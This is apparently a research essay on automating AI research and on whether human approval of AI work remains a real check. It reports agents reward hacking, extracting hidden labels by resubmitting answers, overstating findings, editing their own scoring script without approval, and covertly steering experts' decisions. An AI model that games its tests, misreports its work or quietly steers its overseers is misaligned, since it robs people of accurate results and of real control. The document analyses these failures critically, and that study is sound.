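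Human labelers can also consistently make the same mistake. In Anthropic's earlier work, contractors rewarded evasive answers, and the assistant learned to dodge sensitive questions. The version trained with AI feedback was almost never evasive, so in this case replacing the human labels corrected the mistake.

The method also created new problems. With too much training, the model became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies. The researchers noticed and reworded some principles, which seemed to help. Diagrams of the method leave out this step, in which a person judges that a score no longer reflects the quality it is meant to measure. The judgment was easy in this case because anyone can recognise a canned phrase.

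The model's written critiques were a poor guide to how it revised its answers. Many were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revised answers were generally less harmful, and larger models revised about as well without a critique. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more visible, but warned that AI supervision means "further automating (and quite possibly obscuring) decision making".

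### Rewards without human labels

According to *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), people used to set the training data and the objective, but models now create their own data and challenges and learn to reward themselves.

How much human checking remains depends on where the reward comes from. In mathematics or coding, a program can often compare the answer with a known solution or run the code. No person judges individual answers, but someone chose the problems and decided what counts as solving them. Other methods have no known solution or test to check against. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes some that reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, or for being confident. The paper argues that the model's present ability to judge limits all such methods. If a model makes the same mistake in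 seven out of ten answers to a question, a majority vote rewards the mistake.

### Correction without an answer key

In self-correction, an AI system finds and changes its own errors without a person deciding on the change. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined why early results looked good. In the earlier experiments, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the process as soon as they matched, so the model could never change a right answer into a wrong one.

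Huang and colleagues ran the procedure both ways. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and tried again.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with answer key | Revised once, no key | Revised twice, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

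GPT-4 got 191 of 200 mathematics questions right at first and 178 after reviewing its answers, so it must have changed at least 13 correct answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge their own reasoning, and that asking a model to review an answer can itself push the model to change it. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, scored 62% before revising its answers and between 43.5% and 58% after one revision, depending on how the request was worded.

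Suppose a model gets a share *A* of its answers right at first. On review it fixes a share *f* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. Its accuracy rises only if

(1 − *A*) × *f* > *A* × *s*

This condition becomes harder to meet as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7%. By the formula, GPT-3.5 would gain accuracy as long as it spoiled fewer than about 14% of its right answers. The limit for the DeepSeek model is lower, at about 1%, mostly because it has fewer errors to fix.

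As a further reason, the paper proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. The evidence is thin because a model with 94% accuracy on 500 problems makes only about 30 errors, and a correction rate of 16.7% means it fixed about five of them. More surprisingly, a Claude model detected only 10% of its errors yet corrected 29%, so a second attempt can evidently fix a mistake the model didn't recognise. All of the models did worse when they were told where the error was.

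The "cannot" in the 2023 title is now too strong. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reports one case in which Phi-4-reasoning, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, improved from 74% to 78.3% on a test of inferring causes from correlations. The experiment doesn't show whether that training made the difference. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that a model that improves after running code or searching for evidence has received new information, so its improvement doesn't prove that it can recognise its own mistakes.

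*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes self-correction without outside feedback as limited. It adds that a model's explanation of an error may not match the model's accuracy and confidence in other sessions. An engineer who asks a model why it went wrong should therefore treat the reply as a hypothesis to test.

Some systems combine the two kinds of correction. *AREX* (2026) presents a research agent that gathers evidence, writes an answer and gives it a confidence score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise it does more research or starts again. Although the evidence comes from outside the model, the model scores its own answer, so the system accepts a wrong answer if the model is confident enough in it. People choose the threshold, but that helps little if the scores are poor predictors of correctness.

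### Systems that edit themselves

Three systems that edit models or agents use an outside test to decide which changes were good. SEAL (Zweiger and colleagues) changes a model's weights. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code but not the underlying model. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI, 2026) describes AIDE², in which one agent rewrites the code of another that does machine-learning research.

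| | SEAL | Darwin Gödel Machine | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system proposes | Training examples, or settings for its own next update | A new feature for its own code | A rewrite of a research agent's code |
| How the test works | The updated model answers questions with known answers | The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, then up to 200 | The new agent does research tasks, which a program scores on hidden data |
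| What the system keeps | Edits that improve the answers, as examples to learn from | Every version that runs and can still edit code | Only a version that beats the best so far |
| Where the change goes | The model's weights | An archive from which later versions branch | The code that the next round edits |
| What people fix | Questions and answers, the form of the edits, the update method | The tasks, the archive and how it supplies parents, the underlying model | The tasks, the budgets, the rule for keeping a version, both models |

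In SEAL's main experiment, the model read a passage, wrote out its implications, trained on them, and then answered questions without seeing the passage. It answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, 46.3% after training on material written by the much larger GPT-4.1, and 47% with SEAL. On a set of visual puzzles, 72.5% of SEAL's edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before the model had learned to write them. The researchers tested only eight puzzles, with five attempts each, and had picked ones the model could solve with the right settings. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

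SEAL needs questions with known answers, which most text doesn't come with. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own test questions while the passage is still in its context. This would let the method run on any text, but it would remove the outside check. A model that misread the passage could write a question based on the misreading and then reward itself for giving the answer it expected. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code, while SEAL allows only training data and settings fed into a fixed update method.

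The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from a theoretical system that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues used coding tests instead. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agent gave itself finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts and pick the best.

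The best agent on SWE-bench descended from two versions that scored worse than their parents, which a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded. People wrote the rule for which versions stayed in the archive, and the agent couldn't change it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have since made the procedure that proposes changes editable as well.

AIDE² ran for eight days, proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two more runs kept two and four rewrites. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' version on four benchmarks not used for selection. One of these covered weather forecasting, which none of the selection tasks did.

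Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement, but in the main run an unchanged agent built by Weco's engineers did the rewriting. They also tested whether an improved agent would be better at improving agents. Over three runs with each agent in charge, the average scores were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' version, too close to show which was the better improver. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives some evidence that improved agents are better improvers, since its gains levelled off when the researchers stopped the editing agent from improving. Neither result shows self-improvement accelerating without limit.

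### The choice of test

Even with an outside test, agents can learn to score well without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which draws on thousands of runs with three leading models, treats it as a central way that self-improving systems fail. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the self-improvement loop could amplify misalignment from one generation of agents to the next.

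The results from AIDE² are somewhat encouraging. Srikanth and colleagues gave its agents a different kind of task, writing fast code for graphics chips, and checked whether the gains survived in real training programs. The first agent hacked the reward in 21 of 38 cases (55%) and the last in 12 (32%), though nobody had selected for less hacking. The researchers don't know which rewrites caused the drop. One possible cause is an instruction, added during the run, that reminds the model that its work will be scored on data it can't see. If so, the good behaviour may last only as long as the model expects a hidden check.

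The same run shows how hard it is to keep an agent from altering its own test. One task's scoring script crashed whenever any test case failed, and the final agent came with a patch that prevented the crash. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the flaw when it could have exploited it, and the repair seems sensible. But no person approved the change, and a system that can repair the scoring could also make it more lenient. For this reason, the results on the four outside benchmarks are better evidence.

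There is also pressure to let the test change. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that self-improving agents slow down or stall once they have learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. The Cambridge team and its partners offer a method for overcoming this limit, and Srikanth and colleagues cite work in which the evaluators evolve alongside the agents. A harder test is useful if the old one no longer separates good agents from better ones, but if AI also writes the new test, a rising score no longer has a fixed meaning. People then need their own measure to tell whether a higher score reflects progress or drift.

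AI's weakness at judging its own results currently slows the shift from human judgments to AI feedback. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that an open-ended loop may halt after one round if the AI can't tell whether its work is good. People also wrote the scoring rules for *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues on supervising stronger models.

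### Counting the human decisions

The table below compares AIDE² with an idealised team of engineers who improve the same agent by hand.

| Decision | Engineers | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a better agent | People, once | People, once |
| Which tasks and hidden data to use | People, once | People, once |
| What to change | People, every round | An agent |
| Whether the test result is sound | People, every round | A program and an AI reviewer |
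| Whether to keep the change | People, every round | A fixed rule |
| When to stop | People, once | People, once |
| Whether to install the result in a product | People, once | People, once |

With AIDE², people make four decisions instead of seven in a single cycle, and four instead of 301 over 99 rounds, because the three decisions they no longer make were repeated every round. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, since engineers could also adopt a fixed rule and would be unlikely to try 99 rewrites in eight days. Still, a person who repeatedly decides whether to keep a change has many chances to notice that the test rewards the wrong thing. With AIDE², that person has to get the test right before the run begins or discover the fault afterwards.

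This is hard to discover afterwards. Whoever decides whether to install the final agent must assess seven layers of rewrites, and Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which parts contribute to performance and which do nothing. That person would have to rely mostly on test scores, so their approval could hardly be more reliable than the tests. People should therefore approve any change to the scoring during a run, as well as choose the tests. They should also keep a separate set of tasks that the loop never uses, as Weco did with its four outside benchmarks, and check the agent's results on those tasks before installing it.

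## Experiments on whether AI can make research decisions

The engineers who built AIDE² fixed the tasks and the scoring, and let an agent decide what to change. Such choices depend on research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines this as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Anthropic still says that people have better research taste than AI. Several groups tried to measure parts of it in 2026. They found that agents did very well when people gave them a problem and a way to score answers, but badly when they had to work out for themselves what would count as a good answer.

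### Searching for a higher score

The clearest success is the April 2026 project on supervising stronger models. A small model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a larger model has to learn from the labels without copying the mistakes. Wen and colleagues measured success as the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(accuracy reached − small model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − small model's accuracy)

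If the small model is right 60% of the time, and the larger one would reach 80% if trained on correct labels, a method that gets the larger model to 70% scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time in total and about $18,000. The human score is a modest baseline because the two researchers probably worked about 100 hours between them and adjusted existing methods, while the agents devised new ones and could submit unlimited attempts for scoring.

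People made several decisions before the agents began. They picked a problem with a single objective score, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges made it unusually suited to automation. They also chose the models and the data, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. With those starting points, the agents scored more than four times the human result. Without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and scored just under three times the human result. A fixed workflow, however, made them do worse.

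The winning methods didn't all work elsewhere. The best one, which the agents had developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance on coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, they gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect their crude set-up was the cause, and they tested only one idea.

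The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed a single answer, resubmitted, and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge. The researchers disqualified these entries, but whenever they patched the scoring, the agents found new tricks.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides evidence on whether the fault-fixing agents described earlier needed their starting points. Twenty-eight safety researchers, with up to eight hours each, contributed 30 ideas. For every fault that people had worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison gave the agents an advantage, since their winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts and the people could not revise their ideas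 after seeing a result. In a more informative test, 30 runs that began from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that starting points helped. Chen and colleagues also gave five agents five different human ideas and saw no gain, so variety alone doesn't explain the difference. Their agents ran on a newer model and began by reading a shared literature survey, and either change might have made the starting points unnecessary.

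### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tested whether AI can make a smaller decision, namely what to do next in the middle of an investigation. *When AI builds itself* describes a review of real sessions from early 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on problems such as a training run that kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour. Various models read the session up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

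Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. To check whether the judge was biased towards models, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. The models won only about 20% of the time in that test.

Because of this selection, a model could win 64% of the detours without being the better researcher. If two equally good researchers make choices that vary in quality independently, the second will do better 75% of the time on the worse half of the first one's choices and 25% of the time on the better half. Both of Anthropic's figures are slightly below what this comparison predicts for an equally good model, though the comparison is rough because Anthropic didn't divide the sessions into halves.

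It's also unclear how common each kind of moment is. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of detours and 20% of strong moves, and every moment is one or the other, it would beat researchers overall only if detours made up more than 68% of their decisions. Anthropic itself says the test isn't a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgment.

The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because the models faced the same moments. There were only 129 moments, so each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The models probably improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The judging is also weak because nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge knew where the researcher's choice had led but had to guess where the model's would have led. The researcher had also chosen the problem and done the work leading up to each moment.

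### Measuring research taste

TasteVal tests a model's research decisions by running the experiments it chooses. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. To separate deciding from coding, they have the tested model design each experiment and interpret the result, while a second AI system, the same in every run, writes the code. The tested model may use one H100, a chip common in AI research, for up to 40 hours. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same limits, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

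The main measure is a compute multiplier:

expert's computing time to reach a score / model's computing time to reach the same score

A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the models' final scores have doubled only about every 15 months. Models are therefore getting much faster at matching the experts but pulling ahead of them more slowly.

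The AI models were still worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was meaningful. The best experts began by measuring how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either. Prime Intellect, an AI company that ran agents on another task with a fixed target, likewise saw no fundamentally new method, but it found large differences in how well models chose their experiments.

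TasteVal does not test picking the problem, which is the first part of its own definition of taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agree with each other an estimated 77% of the time. The test measures only agreement with people, and nobody ran the proposals to find out who was right. Many models also change their answer when the order of the two options changes, so *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) credits a model only if it answers correctly in both orders.

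### Inventing a method and answering an open question

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task set by Epoch AI, in which agents had to discover a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The published technique lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments that cost thousands of dollars. The agents overstated their findings in their write-ups, so a manager who read only those would have overrated the work. People chose the technique that the agents had to match and judged the results.

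Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more freedom. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the agents could not look up the answers, and asked researchers who had worked on those papers to grade the results. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model built for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing for experiments.

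The agents handled the engineering, repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments, and they began with hypotheses much like the human researchers' initial ones. But the papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

Most problems came from decisions about the project's direction. One agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, got a promising result from the first, and stopped exploring after five hours. The other tried six approaches, abandoned them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. An AI reviewer kept rejecting the drafts, often for faults the human graders later identified, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

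Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

Two questions are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The lead researchers openly doubt that runaway self-improvement is near. The researchers also required a paper, so an agent with nothing to report had no way to say so. On the other hand, people gave the agents an extra day and asked them to rewrite papers that were hard to read, which should have helped.

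Newer models have since come out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the evaluation organisation METR, finds that public models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimization tasks, and that they are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, from the same month, tested five models on 25 research challenges in which agents had to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five fell below the target.

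### Why a fixed score makes such a difference

A fixed score lets an agent make up for poor judgment by making many attempts. Suppose that one in five of an expert's ideas works, but only one in 50 of an agent's. If the agent can try 150 ideas, there is a 95% chance that at least one will work, and the agent can use the score to find it. An expert with a single attempt has a 20% chance of success. Without the score, an agent that can't tell its ideas apart has only a 2% chance of picking one that works. Wen and colleagues similarly ask whether automated research needs taste at all or just enough diversity.

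Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this by hiding the score on four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both drops are in the expected direction, but with only four tasks neither is statistically significant, and the experts the models were compared with could see the score. Both models built their own tests to replace the missing score, and Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

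The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had plenty of feedback, but feedback alone isn't enough. An author can't learn from a tenth "weak reject" which of several possible changes would help, but can learn this from a numerical score that moves a little with each small change. Open-ended research also includes decisions that a score doesn't settle, such as what evidence would answer the question and when to give up on an approach.

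Epoch AI's result complicates this explanation, because the gain from a training technique is also measured as a number. Perhaps a score helps most when attempts take few resources and many small improvements add up to a good answer. Inventing a technique may require an idea that looks no better than the others until it is nearly complete. One of the two models, Fable 5, may also have done worse because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues note.

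The human baselines also differed. Wen and colleagues' agents had to beat a week of human tuning, whereas the other two studies compared agents with finished research that people had thought worth publishing. Some of the gap between success and failure therefore comes from the harder comparison. Weaker models don't explain the gap, since the agents that failed on open questions ran on newer models than those that reached 0.97.

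### Competence and authority

An agent is competent at a decision if it tends to choose well. It has authority over a decision if its choice takes effect without someone else's approval. The experiments measured competence and gave agents very little authority.

| Study | What the agents decided | What people still decided |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Which ideas to try and how to test them | The problem, data, score and starting points; which entries to disqualify |
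| Anthropic's next-step test | One suggestion, which nobody carried out | The problem and the step actually taken |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Each experiment, what its result meant, which version to submit | The problem, score, rules and computing limit |
| Owen and Bye | Which technique to develop and how to test it | The technique to match and the verdict |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Hypotheses, data, experiments and conclusions | The question, budget, deadline, form of the output and verdict |

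An agent doesn't have to be better than a person to deserve some authority, as the earlier comparison of a routine experiment with a public release showed. A TasteVal run is like the routine experiment, since its 40 hours of computing cost about $100.

Being better is not always enough either, because agents' results are only useful evidence of their competence if someone else does the scoring. Wen and colleagues' agents were extremely good at raising the score, but one way they did it was by extracting the answers. People controlled the scoring, so they could throw out those entries. If the agents had controlled it, the entries could have stood, and the agents would have looked more competent than they were.

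A model's average multiplier can also hide differences between tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn report are often orders of magnitude. These differences matter little over hundreds of small experiments, but a good average doesn't show that a model can be trusted with a single decision to stop monitoring agents, which none of these studies tested.

The best argument for giving agents more authority comes from Chen and colleagues, whose agents did just as well without human ideas. If that result holds up, a person who insists on choosing the method only adds delay. But it doesn't show that agents should decide which failures to work on. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Agents that set priorities by what they could measurably improve would neglect those failures, however well they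 designed experiments.

Nobody has yet compared agents with people at choosing which research problem to work on. A fair trial might give each the same computing power for six months and have outsiders judge which programme achieved more. The judges would first have to agree on how to weigh gains in capability against gains in safety. Agents could inform that weighting, but their skill at research would give them no special claim to decide it.

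## Experiments on whether human approval is a real check

A company can reserve a decision for a person and still let an agent make it in practice. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained how this happens in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A chief scientist who must approve every large training run has formal authority over those runs, but whether she has real authority depends on what she knows when she signs.

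### What happens when proposals multiply

Aghion and Tirole's model has a manager, who holds the formal authority, and a subordinate, who proposes projects. The manager finds out which project is best with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed manager picks the project she wants. An uninformed manager approves whatever an informed subordinate recommends. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The subordinate therefore effectively decides in this share of cases:

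(1 − *E*) × *e*

Rubber-stamping means approving a proposal without forming one's own judgment of it. In the model, this is sensible because the two people's interests partly coincide and an informed recommendation is better on average than no project. These assumptions are much less safe if the subordinate is an AI agent that may be misaligned, which is another reason to wait when nobody can judge a proposal.

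Suppose a reviewer has time to study six proposals a day properly, and the agent is informed about 90% of what it proposes.

| Proposals a day | *E* | Agent effectively decides | Proposals a day settled by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 36% | 3.6 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 63% | 12.6 |
| 60 | 0.1 | 81% | 48.6 |
| 120 | 0.05 | 85.5% | 102.6 |

The reviewer's formal authority is the same in every row. She could keep real authority over the six most important proposals by spending her time on them, but somebody has to pick those six. At AI companies, other AI systems do most of this sorting, and people look at a tiny part of what agents do. The model also assumes that a person knows whether she has formed her own view, which is doubtful.

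### The 86% trial

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that when experts work with agents, the agent writes the code and the expert makes the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026), a randomized trial with 50 professional analysts who specialise in working out causes from data. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), 65% of the analysts had a graduate degree or at least six years' experience, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert.

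Each analyst spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to study invented data from a farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advice service that about 40% of its members had joined. Its board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by roughly 3% to 4%, and to close it otherwise, but hadn't said how to measure productivity. The analysts had to make four choices, each with two defensible options, and any one choice could move the estimate by several percentage points.

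| Choice | Options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield for each unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | Equal, or in proportion to production | 90% |
| Method | Compare how farms changed over time, or compare their levels with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Farms covered | Those that joined, or the whole membership | 81% |

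For each analyst and each choice, a virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent had hidden instructions to raise that option and make the best honest case for it. It could not invent data, and it could change its mind if the evidence clearly favored the other option. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Some of those matches were luck, because a coin flip determined the agent's option and an analyst who ignored it would still match it half the time. If the flip determined a share *q* of the analysts' choices, then *q* + (1 − *q*)/2 = 0.86, so *q* is 72%. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the same figure directly, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 83%. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the analysts had formal authority over every choice, but the agent had real authority over nearly three-quarters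 of them.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports 38 cases in which the analyst had taken a side before the agent gave its opinion. When the agent then disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst read the background material for more than 40 minutes and wrote a detailed plan, but when the agent argued against two parts of it, the analyst typed "Okay, let use you recomendation". More often, in 39% of the choices, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

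A fifth coin flip set which final recommendation the agent favored, and this had less effect. When the agent leaned toward expanding the service, 54% of analysts recommended it, against 36% when the agent leaned the other way, a difference that could be chance. By then, the earlier choices had largely determined the recommendation, so an executive who reserved only that last step for herself would have had little control over the outcome. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the agent's assigned leanings predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer.

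Afterwards, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. They were asked for their reasons, not whether the agent had influenced them, so those who left it out weren't necessarily denying its influence. But analysts who had followed the agent on every choice rated their confidence at 71 out of 100, close to the 73 reported by the rest. Another Ifeng report, *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), adds that experience, education and distrust of AI did not reliably protect people.

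This casts doubt on the survey that Chan and colleagues proposed, in which staff would record AI's part in each important decision. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) makes the same point about asking people how much they relied on AI. A session log showing who first raised each option would be better evidence than people's memories.

### How much the trial proves

Of the 11 other analysts who did the task without AI, six made a serious error in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used Claude. Those without AI took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the Claude users. They had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or motivation. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that taking agents away from people to protect their judgment would do more harm than good. The agent helped with the parts of the task that have a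 right answer, but it also took over the judgment calls.

The agent was instructed to argue for one side, so the 86% is hard to apply to ordinary use. The study used a single task with synthetic data, and the analysts were new to farming. Just under a third had two years' experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. No comparison group heard a human colleague argue the same cases, which matters because people also defer to one another. KIberblick connects the result with anchoring, the pull of whatever answer comes up first, which psychologists described in 1974.

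The 86% figure is not a failure rate, because both options were defensible and an analyst with no strong preference loses little by following advice. Deference becomes a problem when everyone gets the same advice. Without instructions, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten safety teams at a company all use that model, their agreement may reflect the model's tendencies more than the evidence, and a reviewer looking for mistakes would find none because each choice would be defensible.

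### Accepting advice that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Studying it requires cases where the machine is wrong, so psychologists have mostly studied it in settings other than AI development. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick put students in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that usually alerted them to problems. When the computer failed to report a problem, the students using it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without a computer. Many also followed the computer's instructions when reliable instruments showed that the instructions were wrong.

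Expertise helps less than one would hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with a rating that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced readers were right 82% of the time when the suggested rating was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study of 50 mammogram readers in which the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. It also cites estate agents who let a false asking price influence their valuations as much as students did, but were more likely to deny it.

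Recent experiments with language models support the same conclusion. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people took AI advice on purchases and personal problems. Some of the AI advisors had a hidden objective to promote a worse option. These advisors shifted preferences toward that option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions, and at least 75% of people still called them helpful. The participants were ordinary consumers and the advisors were built to mislead them, so the size of the shift is weak evidence about how research staff would respond, but the results do show that a user's satisfaction is not evidence of good advice.

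*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, a 2026 study, examines a situation closer to the one an AI company faces. Twenty professionals used the same agent on a data-science test from a real hiring process. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, which left some of the test unfinished. The sample is small, but the result makes sense alongside the 86% trial, because expertise helps people catch errors but helps much less when they are choosing between two reasonable options.

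### Whether overseeing AI wears out the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with use. A person working with an agent has to supervise it while pursuing her own goal. After repeated requests for permission, she stops paying close attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. The records she would need to read are long, and the agent produces them faster than she can follow. So she takes shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's plan to describe accurately what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

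A person who approves an agent's work also gets less practice at doing that work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, since the operator of a highly automated system is least prepared to step in on the rare occasions when intervention is needed. Mitchell and colleagues add that inattentive approvals could be used as human feedback in later training and reward agents for work that people find easy to approve without checking carefully.

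Approval fatigue is well documented, but much of the evidence cited on fading skills comes from other kinds of automation, people's own reports or short studies. In a randomized trial described in Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 50% on a quiz about it, compared with 67% for those without, according to PPC Land's *ai coding tools could be stealing tomorrows expertise while boosting todays productivity*. Developers who used the AI for explanations, rather than having it do the work, avoided this drop. The trial shows that people learned less of something new, not that they lost skills they already had. Requarth notes that nobody has yet followed scientists over time to see how AI changes their thinking in their own field. Weaker learning is still a worry for an AI company,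 because the junior researchers who now leave the coding to agents are its future reviewers.

### Where human review improves results

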